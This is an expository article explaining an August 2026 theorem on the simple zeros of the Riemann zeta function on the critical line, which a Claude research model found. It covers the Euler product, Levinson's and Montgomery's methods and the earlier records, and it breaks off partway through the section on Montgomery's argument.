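# Claude's August 2026 theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function

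## The zeta function, its zeros and the matrix terms the proof uses

The Riemann zeta function is a function of one complex variable. The distribution of the prime numbers depends on its zeros, the points at which it equals 0, and number theorists have studied them since Bernhard Riemann's paper of 1859. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a theorem that at least two thirds of the zeros, excluding the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are simple and lie on the critical line. A zero is simple if the function's derivative is not 0 there, and the critical line is a vertical line in the complex plane. The best earlier result had reached about 42%. An unreleased research version of Claude, the company's language model, found the proof. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) presents it. Alpöge and Furman, both mathematicians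 at Anthropic, checked the argument and take responsibility for its correctness.

The proof combines number theory, which supplies the zeros and their link to the primes, with linear algebra, which it uses to count zeros. It encodes a large batch of zeros in one symmetric matrix, then uses an inequality about the matrix's eigenvalues to show that many of those zeros lie on the critical line. The definitions need little more than school mathematics and a basic grasp of complex numbers. All logarithms are natural.

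### A sum over whole numbers and a product over primes

For a real number $s$ greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

At $s = 2$ the sum is $\pi^2/6$, about 1.645, which Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. At $s = 1$ the sum grows without limit, so the definition has to start to the right of 1.

Euler also noticed that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime $p$:

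$$\zeta(s) = \prod_p \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

This follows from expanding each factor as the geometric series $1 + p^{-s} + p^{-2s} + \cdots$ and multiplying everything out, choosing one term from each series. The term $1/60^s$, for instance, comes from choosing $1/4^s$ from the series for 2, $1/3^s$ from the series for 3, $1/5^s$ from the series for 5, and 1 from all the others. No other choice produces it, because 60 factors into primes in only one way. Every whole number has this property, so each term of the sum appears exactly once. Conrey, in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a chapter for general readers, describes the product formula as nothing more than a restatement of unique factorization. The product also converges fairly quickly. At $s = 2$, the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 alone multiply to 1.595.

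Riemann let $s$ be a complex number, $s = \sigma + it$, so that $n^s$ means $n^\sigma(\cos(t\log n) + i\sin(t\log n))$. The bracket has absolute value 1, so only $\sigma$ affects the size of the terms, and the sum converges when $\sigma > 1$. There are no zeros in that region, because the product converges and none of its factors is 0. The zeros are all further left, where the sum does not converge and the function needs another definition.

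One way to get further left is to subtract twice the even-numbered terms from the sum, which flips their signs:

$$(1 - 2^{1-s})\,\zeta(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} - \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The alternating series on the right converges whenever $\sigma > 0$, so dividing it by the factor on the left defines zeta there too. At $s = 1/2$ the alternating series is about 0.605 and the factor is about −0.414, so $\zeta(1/2)$ is about −1.46, although the original sum diverges there. Riemann found a formula that works for every complex $s$ except $s = 1$, where zeta is infinite. This extension is the only complex-differentiable function that agrees with the original sum wherever that sum converges.

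### The nontrivial zeros and their mirror images

Riemann also proved a symmetry, the functional equation, which relates the values of zeta at $s$ and at $1 - s$. Bombieri, in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, gives it in this form:

$$\pi^{-s/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right)\zeta(s) = \pi^{-(1-s)/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{1-s}{2}\right)\zeta(1-s).$$

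Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to complex numbers. It is never 0, but it is infinite at 0, −1, −2 and so on. At $s = -2$, the gamma factor on the left is infinite while the right-hand side is finite, so $\zeta(-2)$ must be 0. The same reasoning gives a zero at every negative even integer. These are the trivial zeros, and they play no further part.

Every other zero lies in the critical strip, the region $0 < \sigma < 1$. The Euler product rules out zeros with $\sigma > 1$, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin each showed in 1896 that there are none with $\sigma = 1$. The functional equation then shows that the only zeros with $\sigma \le 0$ are the trivial ones. The zeros inside the strip are called the nontrivial zeros. A nontrivial zero is usually written $\rho = \beta + i\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is its height. The lowest one above the real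 axis is near $1/2 + 14.13i$, and the next few have heights of about 21.02, 25.01, 30.42 and 32.94.

Each zero $\rho$ of zeta has a multiplicity, written $m$ or $m_\rho$, as a root of a polynomial does. The polynomial $(x-2)^3(x-5)$ has two distinct roots, 2 with multiplicity 3 and 5 with multiplicity 1, so it has four roots counted with multiplicity. The zero $\rho$ has multiplicity $m$ if zeta behaves near $\rho$ like a nonzero constant times $(s-\rho)^m$, and it is simple if $m = 1$. Nobody has found a zero of zeta that is not simple, but a proof has to allow for one. Counts of zeros in this subject normally include multiplicity.

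The nontrivial zeros come in symmetric families. Zeta takes real values on the real axis, which implies that if $\rho$ is a zero then so is its complex conjugate $\beta - i\gamma$, its reflection in the real axis. It is therefore enough to study zeros with positive height. The functional equation adds $1 - \rho$ to the family. Combining the two symmetries gives a zero at

$$1 - \bar\rho = (1-\beta) + i\gamma,$$

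which has the same height as $\rho$, and the same multiplicity, but sits on the other side of the vertical line $\beta = 1/2$. That line is the critical line. A zero at $0.7 + 1000i$, if there were one, would bring with it a zero at $0.3 + 1000i$. A zero with $\beta = 1/2$ is its own mirror image and needs no partner.

A nontrivial zero is therefore either a single on-line zero or half of an off-line pair. In *Zeta zeros on the critical line*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) call this symmetry elementary but fundamental to their argument. It is also fundamental to the August 2026 proof, where an on-line zero and an off-line pair contribute differently to the matrix.

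### How many zeros there are

In 1905 Hans von Mangoldt proved that the number of nontrivial zeros with height between 0 and $T$, counted with multiplicity, is

$$N(T) = \frac{T}{2\pi}\log\frac{T}{2\pi e} + O(\log T),$$

where $e = 2.718\ldots$ and the last term stands for an error no larger than some fixed multiple of $\log T$. At $T = 100$ the main term is $15.92 \times 1.767$, or about 28.1. The true number is 29. Weisstein (2002), in *A072080*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists exact counts at powers of ten, and the agreement holds up well:

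| Height $T$ | Main term of the formula | Actual number of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 647.7 | 649 |
| 10,000 | 10,142.1 | 10,142 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,747,144.6 | 1,747,146 |

Most of the shortfall at 100 comes from a constant that the main term omits. A formula in the related OEIS entry *A135297* adds 7/8, which raises 28.1 to 29.0.

Because of the logarithm, the zeros get closer together as the height grows. The average gap near height $T$ is about $2\pi/\log(T/2\pi)$, which is roughly 2.3 at height 100 and 0.5 at height one million. Alpöge and Furman work with the zeros between heights $T$ and $2T$, and let $T$ tend to infinity. From here on, $N$ without brackets is the number of nontrivial zeros in that range, counted with multiplicity. For $T$ equal to one million, $N$ is nearly two million.

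This formula counts the zeros across the whole width of the strip without locating them, so a separate count of the zeros on the critical line can be compared with it. Bombieri explains how a computer does this. Multiplying zeta by an explicit factor that is never 0 on the critical line gives a function that takes only real values there, and that function has a zero wherever it changes sign. If the number of sign changes up to some height equals the total number of zeros up to that height, counted with multiplicity, then every zero in the range is simple and on the line. Up to height 100, this means finding 29 sign changes. Goldston and Suriajaya cite the largest such check, which Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian published in 2021 and which found that all 12,363,153,437,138 zeros up to a height of about three trillion are simple and on the line. A finite check cannot establish any proportion for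 the infinitely many zeros above it.

### How the zeros shape the primes

Adding up waves built from the zeros reveals the primes. A zero on the critical line at height $\gamma$ gives the wave $\cos(\gamma\log x)$. Conrey plots these curves for the first nine zeros and adds them up. The individual curves look unremarkable, but their sum dips sharply when $x$ is a prime. At $x = 3$, 5 and 7 the sum is about −4.5, −4.1 and −3.6, whereas at $x = 6$ it is about −0.2. Adding more zeros makes the dips sharper and brings out smaller ones at prime powers such as 4, 8 and 9. Waves from higher zeros oscillate faster, and in this sense each zero contributes finer detail to the sequence of primes, as Anthropic put it when announcing the theorem. The explicit formula makes the relation exact by equating a sum over the zeros with a sum over the prime powers.

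The waves also have sizes, and here the real part $\beta$ comes in. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$. Carl Friedrich Gauss had guessed that the chance of a number near $x$ being prime is about $1/\log x$, which leads to the estimate

$$\mathrm{Li}(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{\log t}$$

for $\pi(x)$. (The integrand blows up at $t = 1$, and the integral has a standard interpretation that gets around this.) In Riemann's formula for $\pi(x)$, each zero adds a wave to this estimate, and the wave grows like $x^\beta$, up to a logarithm. A zero on the critical line therefore disturbs the prime count by something on the scale of $\sqrt{x}$. An off-line pair is worse, because one of its two members always has $\beta$ greater than 1/2. A pair at 0.7 and 0.3 would keep producing errors on a scale close to $x^{0.7}$, however far out one went.

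The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that this never happens: every nontrivial zero has $\beta = 1/2$. Riemann wrote in 1859 that it was very likely true, and that he had put the search for a proof aside after a few quick attempts. It remained open until November 2026, when, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported, Alpöge announced a proof that he had found working with Claude. Bombieri gives an equivalent statement purely about primes:

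$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{Li}(x) + O(\sqrt{x}\,\log x).$$

In other words, Gauss's estimate is never off by more than a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}\log x$. Conrey's figures show that there are 5,761,455 primes up to 100 million. Gauss's method, with a sum of the terms $1/\log n$ in place of the integral, predicts about 5,762,210, which is 755 too many. That error is much smaller than $\sqrt{x}\log x$, which is about 184,207 when $x$ is 100 million.

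The Riemann hypothesis concerns only where the zeros are, so a double zero on the critical line would not contradict it. The word "simple" in the August theorem therefore adds a separate requirement.

### Symmetric matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and a square matrix is symmetric if reflecting it in its main diagonal (from top left to bottom right) leaves it unchanged. A small example with most of the features that matter for the proof is

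$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a vector by $J$ swaps its two coordinates, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(y, x)$. Most vectors change direction under the swap, but $(1,1)$ stays the same and $(1,-1)$ becomes $(-1,1)$, which is −1 times the original. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number $\lambda$ such that multiplying some nonzero vector by the matrix is the same as multiplying it by $\lambda$, so the eigenvalues of $J$ are 1 and −1. A real symmetric matrix with $d$ rows has $d$ real eigenvalues, some of which may repeat, and they belong to $d$ mutually perpendicular directions.

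The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For $J$ both sums are 0. The trace is useful in the proof because adding the diagonal entries gives the sum of the eigenvalues without anyone having to know the individual eigenvalues.

The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, and the positive index is the number of its positive eigenvalues. For $J$ the rank is 2 and the positive index is 1. Unlike the trace, neither depends on how large the nonzero eigenvalues are, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as one of 1,000.

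The remaining term is the sum of squares, meaning the sum of the squares of all the entries. For $J$ it is $0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. For a symmetric matrix, it equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which for $J$ is $1^2 + (-1)^2$. To see why, let $A$ be symmetric with entries $a_{ij}$. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $A^2$ is the sum of $a_{ij}a_{ji} = a_{ij}^2$ over all $j$, so the trace of $A^2$ is the sum of all the squared entries. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues of $A^2$, which are the squares of those of $A$. Alpöge and Furman call this quantity the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, describes it simply in terms of squared entries.

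Two other matrices of the same size are worth setting beside $J$:

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Trace | Rank | Positive index | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J$: zeros on the diagonal, ones off it | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros off it | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ones everywhere | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The 2×2 identity matrix and the 2×2 matrix of ones both have trace 2. The identity has two eigenvalues equal to 1, while the matrix of ones has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 2, so its sum of squared eigenvalues is twice as large. Two well-separated simple zeros on the critical line contribute to the proof's matrix roughly as the identity does, with two eigenvalues near 1. A double zero on the line contributes one eigenvalue near 2. Multiplicity therefore lowers the rank and raises the sum of squares for the same trace.

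An off-line pair resembles $J$, and this is easiest to see by treating a matrix as a quadratic form, a recipe that turns a vector into a number. For $J$ the recipe sends $(x,y)$ to

$$2xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x-y)^2,$$

one square with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, matching its one positive and one negative eigenvalue. In the proof an on-line zero contributes the square of a real number, which is never negative. The two members of an off-line pair contribute the squares of two conjugate complex numbers, $a + ib$ and $a - ib$, and these add up to $2a^2 - 2b^2$. The sizes of the eigenvalues will generally differ from 1 and −1, and the trace need not be 0. Only the pattern of signs carries over from $J$: however far from the line the pair may be, it can add at most one to the positive index, although it accounts for at least two zeros.

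## What the theorem states and which records it replaced

The two-thirds theorem concerns the $N$ nontrivial zeros between heights $T$ and $2T$, counted with multiplicity. Write $N_0^s$ for the number of zeros in that range that are simple and on the critical line, and $N_d$ for the number of distinct zeros, which counts each point once whatever its multiplicity. Alpöge and Furman state that, as $T$ tends to infinity,

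$$N_0^s \ge \left(\tfrac23 - o(1)\right)N \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_d \ge \left(\tfrac56 - o(1)\right)N,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to 0 as $T$ grows. The result is unconditional, meaning that the proof assumes neither the Riemann hypothesis nor any other unproved statement. The fractions 2/3 and 5/6 come from the simplest choice of window, the bump-shaped function from which the proof builds its matrix. A better window raises the first to

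$$\frac32 - \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cot\frac{1}{\sqrt2} = 0.67250\ldots$$

and the second to 0.83625.

The bound of 2/3 doesn't imply the bound of 5/6. Suppose a range has eight simple zeros on the critical line and two double zeros, making 12 counted with multiplicity. Then 8/12 are simple and on the line, and 10/12 are distinct, so both bounds hold with equality. If a single zero of multiplicity 4 replaces the two double zeros, the share of simple zeros on the line is still 2/3, but the range has only nine distinct zeros, a share of 3/4. The bound of 5/6 does partly imply the bound of 2/3, and Knausgård (2026), in *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct*, uses this implication for a later and slightly stronger bound. Every zero that isn't simple counts at least twice in $N$, so the number of simple zeros is at least $2N_d - N$. If 5/6 of the zeros are distinct,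 at least 2/3 must be simple, though they could be anywhere in the critical strip.

### What a limiting proportion guarantees

The bounds apply only from some height on. Alpöge and Furman's paper includes a version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and there the statement appears in full. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a height $T_0$ such that, for all $T \ge T_0$,

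$$N_0^s \ge \left(\tfrac23 - \varepsilon\right)N.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for instance, at least 65.6% of the zeros between $T$ and $2T$ are simple and on the line once $T$ is large enough. The paper gives no threshold for $T$, but it does show that the shortfall below 2/3 is at most a constant times $\log\log T/\log T$. That ratio falls slowly, from about 0.12 at a height of three trillion, where the largest numerical check stopped, to about 0.024 at $10^{100}$ and 0.003 at $10^{1000}$.

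The same proportions hold for all the zeros from height 0 up to $T$. This range splits into pieces from $T/2$ to $T$, from $T/4$ to $T/2$ and so on, and the theorem covers every piece above $T_0$. Only finitely many zeros lie below $T_0$, so they do not affect the proportions in the limit.

The theorem also doesn't determine whether a particular zero is simple or on the line, because it gives only a proportion. Even infinitely many exceptions would leave that proportion unchanged if they were sparse enough. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but their share of the whole numbers up to $x$ tends to 0 as $x$ grows.

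The theorem's figure of two thirds is a lower bound. The argument does not cover the remaining third of the zeros, and the theorem does not show that any of them lie off the line. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November has since shown that they all lie on it. Knausgård notes that the hypothesis is not known to imply that every zero is simple.

### Counting sign changes, from Hardy to Selberg

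G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line. He worked with what is now called Hardy's function, $Z(t)$, the real-valued function whose sign changes computers now count. Its absolute value is $|\zeta(1/2+it)|$. Pearce-Crump (2026) outlines the argument in *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros*. Because $Z$ oscillates, its average over a long interval is small, but the average of $|Z|$ is not. If $Z$ kept the same sign throughout the interval, the two averages would have the same size, so $Z$ must change sign somewhere.

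Hardy and J. E. Littlewood then made the comparison separately on about $T$ short intervals, and showed that at least a constant times $T$ zeros lie on the line up to height $T$. In 1932 Carl Ludwig Siegel gave an explicit constant, $\frac{3}{8\pi}e^{-3/2}$, or about 0.027. These results don't give a positive proportion, because the total number of zeros grows like $\frac{T}{2\pi}\log T$. At height $10^{100}$, Siegel's bound accounts for about 0.07% of the zeros, and the percentage keeps falling as the height increases.

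The way mathematicians estimate the average of $|Z|$ limits this approach. They can calculate the average of $Z^2$ much more easily, but rare large values dominate it. For example, if a function has size 1 at 99 sample points and size 100 at one more, its average size is about 2, but the square root of its average square is about 10. An estimate based on squares therefore greatly overstates the function's typical size.

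In 1942 Atle Selberg dealt with this by multiplying $Z(t)$ by $|M(1/2+it)|^2$, where $M$ is a mollifier, a finite sum of the form

$$M(s) = \sum_{n\le y}\frac{b_n}{n^s}.$$

The factor $|M|^2$ is never negative, so multiplying by it creates no false sign changes. Selberg based the coefficients $b_n$ on the series for $\zeta(s)^{-1/2}$. This makes $|M|^2$ roughly $1/|\zeta|$, so it is small where zeta is large, and the product varies much less in size. Selberg could then show that a fixed positive proportion of the zeros lie on the line.

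The earliest explicit value for that proportion, in S.-H. Min's 1947 Oxford thesis, was 1/14,074,731. In 1974 Zhuravlev published a version in Russian that gave 2/21, about 9.5%. Pearce-Crump found that Zhuravlev had lost a factor of 2 in one step, and that the corrected figure was only 2.48%. Pearce-Crump raised it to 6.78%, the best result so far from Selberg's method, by choosing better coefficients and calculating the main average more exactly. Most of the gain came from the calculation, since Zhuravlev's own coefficients give about 5.7% when the average is calculated exactly. He doesn't present 6.78% as competitive for zeta, but he values the method for other functions of the same general kind, where stronger techniques may not be available.

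### Levinson's method

In 1974 Norman Levinson showed by an indirect count that more than a third of the zeros are on the critical line. Conrey, Farmer and colleagues (2025), in *Short mollifiers of the Riemann zeta-function*, trace his method to Andreas Speiser's theorem that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the derivative $\zeta'$ has no non-real zeros to the left of that line. Levinson and Hugh Montgomery sharpened this by matching the non-real zeros of $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ in that region essentially one-to-one. Levinson then showed that $\zeta'$ has at most $N(T)/3$ zeros there, up to a negligible error. So at most a third of the zeros of $\zeta$ are to the left of the line and, by symmetry, at most a third are to the right, which leaves at least a third on it.

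The hard step is the bound on the zeros of $\zeta'$. By the functional equation, those on the left correspond to zeros on the right of the combination

$$V(s) = \zeta(s) + \frac{\zeta'(s)}{\log T}.$$

A function with many zeros in a region has to be large, on average, along the region's edge, so an upper limit on the size of $V$ gives an upper limit on its zeros. The edge in question is the vertical line at $1/2 - R/\log T$, just left of the critical line, where $R$ is a positive number that one can choose freely. A mollifier $\psi$ helps here too. Multiplying $V$ by $\psi$ can add zeros but can't remove any, so a limit on the zeros of $V\psi$ is also a limit on those of $V$. The outcome is

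$$\kappa \ge 1 - \frac1R\log\left(\text{average of } |V\psi|^2 \text{ on that edge}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the limiting proportion of zeros on the critical line and a negligible error is left out.

Levinson's mollifier approximates $1/\zeta$. Multiplying out the reciprocals of the Euler factors gives

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = 1 - \frac1{2^s} - \frac1{3^s} - \frac1{5^s} + \frac1{6^s} - \frac1{7^s} + \frac1{10^s} - \cdots$$

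Cutting this sum off after the term for 3 and multiplying it by zeta gives $1 + 1/5^s - 1/6^s + 1/7^s + \cdots$, which has no terms for 2, 3 or 4. A longer sum removes more terms. This calculation holds only where the series converge, when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but near the critical line the product is still much steadier than zeta on average. Levinson also tapered the coefficients smoothly to 0 at the cutoff $y = T^\theta$. The exponent $\theta$ is called the length of the mollifier, and his argument worked for any $\theta$ below 1/2. When $T$ is one million, the sum has up to 1,000 terms.

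The bound follows from a formula that Conrey and colleagues quote for the average of $|V\psi|^2$. With $R = 1.3$ and $\theta$ close to 1/2, the average is about 2.35. Its logarithm is 0.854, so the bound is $1 - 0.854/1.3 = 0.343$, just over one third. An average of 1 would give 100%. Without a mollifier, the average would grow with $\log T$, and the bound would eventually become negative and therefore useless. For this reason, Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018), in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ are on the critical line*, describe Levinson's method as a gamble. Counting sign changes cannot give a negative answer, but it has never come close to Levinson's proportion.

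### Forty-six years of refinements

Most of the later gains came from a longer mollifier, a better-shaped one, or a better combination of derivatives in $V$. In the example, lengthening the mollifier by raising $\theta$ from 1/2 to 4/7, with everything else unchanged, lowers the average from 2.35 to 2.22 and raises the bound from 34.3% to 38.7%.

But the average is harder to estimate for a longer mollifier. Expanding $|V\psi|^2$ produces a term for every pair of terms in the mollifier, and the proof has to show that most of these nearly cancel. Fairly standard estimates are enough up to $\theta = 1/2$. Beyond that, the errors become exponential sums, which are long sums of rotating complex numbers, and controlling them takes deep results from another part of number theory. Ramachandran Balasubramanian, Brian Conrey and Roger Heath-Brown reached $\theta = 9/17$, about 0.529. In 1989 Conrey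 reached $\theta = 4/7$, about 0.571, using estimates by Jean-Marc Deshouillers and Henryk Iwaniec, and proved that more than two fifths of the zeros are on the line. David Farmer conjectured that the formula for the average holds at every length, and showed that this would put 100% of the zeros on the line. Sandro Bettin and Steven Gonek later showed that the conjecture would imply the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests how hard a proof for all lengths would have been.

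After 1989, most of the effort went into the shape of the mollifier. Hung Bui, Conrey and Matthew Young added a second piece to it. Feng (2010), in *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line*, added a different one, whose coefficients depend on the prime factors of $n$, and announced 41.28%. Other mathematicians then found a gap in the argument. With the length that Feng had fully justified for the new piece, the method gave only 41.07%. Pratt and Robles later supplied the missing estimates and recovered 41.28%. In a 2020 journal paper, Pratt, Robles, Alexandru Zaharescu and Dirk Zeindler designed a mollifier for the whole combination $V$ instead of for zeta alone. The table follows their account of the sequence.

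| Result | Main new ingredient | Proportion on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson, 1974 | The method itself, with length up to 1/2 | more than 1/3 |
| Conrey, 1983 | Adjustable polynomials in the mollifier and in $V$ | 0.3658 |
| Conrey, 1989 | Length up to 4/7 | 0.4088 |
| Bui, Conrey and Young, 2011 | A second piece in the mollifier | 0.4105 |
| Feng, 2012 | A piece built from prime factors | 0.4128 |
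| Pratt and colleagues, 2020 | A mollifier for all of $V$ | 0.4173 |

The last three rows add less than one percentage point in 31 years. The main piece was still limited to 4/7, so researchers could only tune the coefficients, which was laborious. Levinson's original proof took fifty pages and at one point involved 24 simultaneous cancellations, according to Pratt and colleagues. Young later cut the proof to eight pages, but the refinements still needed long calculations. Feng thought the coefficients of his mollifier were too complicated to optimise exactly.

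In 2025, Conrey and colleagues proved that the method gives a positive proportion for mollifiers of every positive length, if $V$ uses a suitable combination of derivatives. Number theorists had long believed that it gives nothing when the mollifier is too short. For small $\theta$ the proportion exceeds $2\theta/3$, and their numerical evidence suggests that this holds up to $\theta = 1/2$, where $2\theta/3$ is 1/3. This improved the results for short mollifiers, but the record for zeta depended on long ones.

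The August proof starts from a different line of work, on the spacing of pairs of zeros, and uses no mollifier. Montgomery used this approach in 1973 to show that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, but only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

### The records the theorem replaced

The sources differ on two of the earlier records. For zeros that are simple and on the line, the August paper gives the previous best as 5/12, while Lamzouri gives 0.407511, and both cite Pratt and colleagues. Lamzouri is right, because Pratt and colleagues give 0.417293 for all zeros on the line and 0.407511 for the simple ones, and their 5/12 theorem concerns only the first figure.

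Heath-Brown and Selberg noticed independently that the zeros Levinson's original method finds are all simple. This holds when $V$ contains only zeta and its first derivative. Later authors added higher derivatives, which raise the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line but no longer guarantee that those zeros are simple. The numbers differ because the record for simple zeros has to be proved without these higher derivatives.

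The August paper gives 0.6603 as the previous record for distinct zeros. That figure comes from Wu's *Distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2012), which improved on the 63.9% that Farmer proved in 1995. But Lamzouri credits Ki and Lee's *Zeros of the derivatives of the Riemann zeta-function* (2012) with more than 70%, as does Knausgård, who cites their Theorem 5. *Some remarks on the differences between ordinates of consecutive zeta zeros* (2016) also cites Ki and Lee for at least 70%. So the record to beat was 70%. It would have been easy to miss because neither the title nor the abstract of Ki and Lee's paper mentions distinct zeros, and Wu's weaker result appeared in print three years later, in 2015.

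With those corrections, the comparison is as follows.

| Proportion of zeros that are | Best unconditional bound before August 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| on the critical line | 0.4173 (Pratt and colleagues) | 0.6725 |
| simple and on the critical line | 0.4075 (Pratt and colleagues) | 0.6725 |
| distinct | more than 0.70 (Ki and Lee) | 0.8362 |

The August theorem improves on the old bounds by a wide margin, whichever figures one uses. For zeros that are simple and on the critical line, the gain is 26.5 percentage points, slightly more than in the August paper's comparison.

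Anthropic described an improvement from 41.6% to 67.2%. These figures are 5/12 (0.41666…) and 0.67250…, both cut off after three decimal places. Ordinary rounding would turn the first into 41.7%, the figure given in an appendix to the August paper. Cutting off the digits is safe for a lower bound, whereas rounding up can claim slightly more than was proved.

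## Montgomery's 1973 argument and why it needed the Riemann hypothesis

Montgomery's conditional two-thirds result came out of a study of pair correlation, the statistics of the differences between zeros, taken over all pairs. Until then, nobody had proved even that infinitely many zeros are simple, with or without the Riemann hypothesis. *The Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Zeta Function* assumes the hypothesis from the first sentence. Much later, it turned out that only one step of the argument needs it, and the August 2026 proof replaces that step.

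### Counting pairs of zeros

We list the $N$ zeros between heights $T$ and $2T$, repeating each one according to its multiplicity, and form all $N^2$ ordered pairs of entries, including each entry paired with itself. We call a pair coinciding if its two entries have the same height, and write $D$ for the number of coinciding pairs. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, entries with the same height are the same zero, so the $m$ entries for a zero of multiplicity $m$ coincide only with each other and give $m^2$ pairs. A simple zero gives one pair, and a double zero gives four.

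Now add up $2 - m$ over the whole list. A simple zero contributes 1, each entry of a double zero contributes 0, and entries of higher multiplicity contribute negative numbers, so the total is at most the number of simple zeros. The twos add up to $2N$. The $m$'s add up to $D$, because each entry coincides with exactly $m$ entries. Therefore

$$\text{number of simple zeros} \ge 2N - D.$$

Every entry coincides with itself, so $D$ is at least $N$. If $D$ could be as large as $2N$, the inequality would not guarantee any simple zeros. Montgomery proved that, under the Riemann hypothesis, $D$ is at most $\frac43N$ in the limit, so at least $\frac23N$ of the zeros are simple.

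Suppose $N = 600$, and ignore the error that vanishes as $T$ grows. There are at most 800 coinciding pairs. Pairing each entry with itself uses 600 of them, leaving at most 200 others. A double zero has two entries and four pairs, so it uses two of these 200. There can therefore be at most 100 double zeros, which account for 200 entries, and the other 400 zeros must be simple. Triple zeros would not lower the number of simple ones further, because a triple zero has three entries and nine pairs. It uses six of the 200, or two per entry, compared with one per entry for a double zero.

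The example with 100 double zeros has 500 distinct zeros, and 500 is also the smallest possible number. This follows from the inequality

$$m^2 \ge 3m - 2,$$

which holds for every whole number $m$ because it says that $(m-1)(m-2)$ is not negative. Adding it up over the distinct zeros gives $D \ge 3N - 2N_d$, so $N_d \ge \frac12(3N - D)$. For $N = 600$ and $D = 800$ that is 500, or five sixths. A simpler inequality, $m^2 \ge 2m - 1$, gives only $N_d \ge 2N - D = 400$, because it is too generous to double zeros:

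| Multiplicity $m$ | Coinciding pairs $m^2$ | $3m - 2$ | $2m - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

The simpler inequality has the advantage of holding for every real number $m$, since it is equivalent to $(m-1)^2 \ge 0$, while the sharper one fails between 1 and 2. (At $m = 1.5$ the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 2.5.) Montgomery's argument can use either because multiplicities are whole numbers, but the eigenvalues in the August proof need not be. Alpöge and Furman describe their main inequality as the matrix form of the simpler one, and they recover the strength of the sharper one by treating the simple zeros on the line separately from the rest.

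### Bounding the coinciding pairs

Nobody can count the coinciding pairs directly without already knowing the multiplicities. Montgomery instead bounded their number by a sum over all $N^2$ pairs, in which each pair has the weight

$$k(u) = \left(\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}\right)^2, \qquad u = (\gamma - \gamma')\,\frac{\log T}{2\pi}.$$

Here $u$ is the difference between the two heights, measured in average gaps, and $k$ is the Fejér kernel. It equals 1 at $u = 0$. For two zeros half an average gap apart it is about 0.41, for one and a half gaps it is about 0.045, and for a whole number of gaps it is exactly 0. Coinciding pairs therefore count in full, and pairs far apart hardly count at all. Since $k$ is never negative for real $u$, discarding every pair that doesn't coincide can only lower the total:

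$$D \le \sum_{\text{all pairs}} k(u) = \left(\tfrac43 + o(1)\right)N.$$

We cannot tell from the total how much of it comes from coinciding pairs. If all 600 zeros in the example are simple, then $D$ is 600 and pairs of close but distinct zeros contribute the other 200. If there are 100 double zeros, coinciding pairs contribute all 800, and the bound has to allow for this case.

Montgomery got the value $\frac43$ from the primes. The link is the function

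$$F(\alpha) = \frac1N \sum_{\text{all pairs}} T^{i\alpha(\gamma-\gamma')}\, w(\gamma - \gamma'), \qquad w(x) = \frac{4}{4+x^2},$$

where $w$ is a mild damping factor, close to 1 for zeros at nearby heights. Each term is a wave in the difference $\gamma - \gamma'$, and $\alpha$ sets its frequency. The explicit formula turns $F(\alpha)$ into a sum over prime powers, which Montgomery could evaluate for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. That range is enough, because the Fejér kernel is a blend of waves with exactly those frequencies:

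$$k(u) = 2\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\cos(2\pi\alpha u)\,d\alpha.$$

Other combinations of the same waves also work if the resulting kernel is 1 at $u = 0$ and never negative for real $u$. Montgomery and Taylor soon found one that lowers $\frac43$ to 1.3275, which raises the proven proportion of simple zeros from 2/3 to 67.25%. The August theorem's better window gives the same constant. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, later work has proved 67.9% with Montgomery's method and 70.4% with a different method.

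### Where the hypothesis enters

The explicit formula contains the zeros themselves, including their real parts. What the primes determine is therefore a sum over the complex differences

$$\rho - \rho' = (\beta - \beta') + i(\gamma - \gamma'),$$

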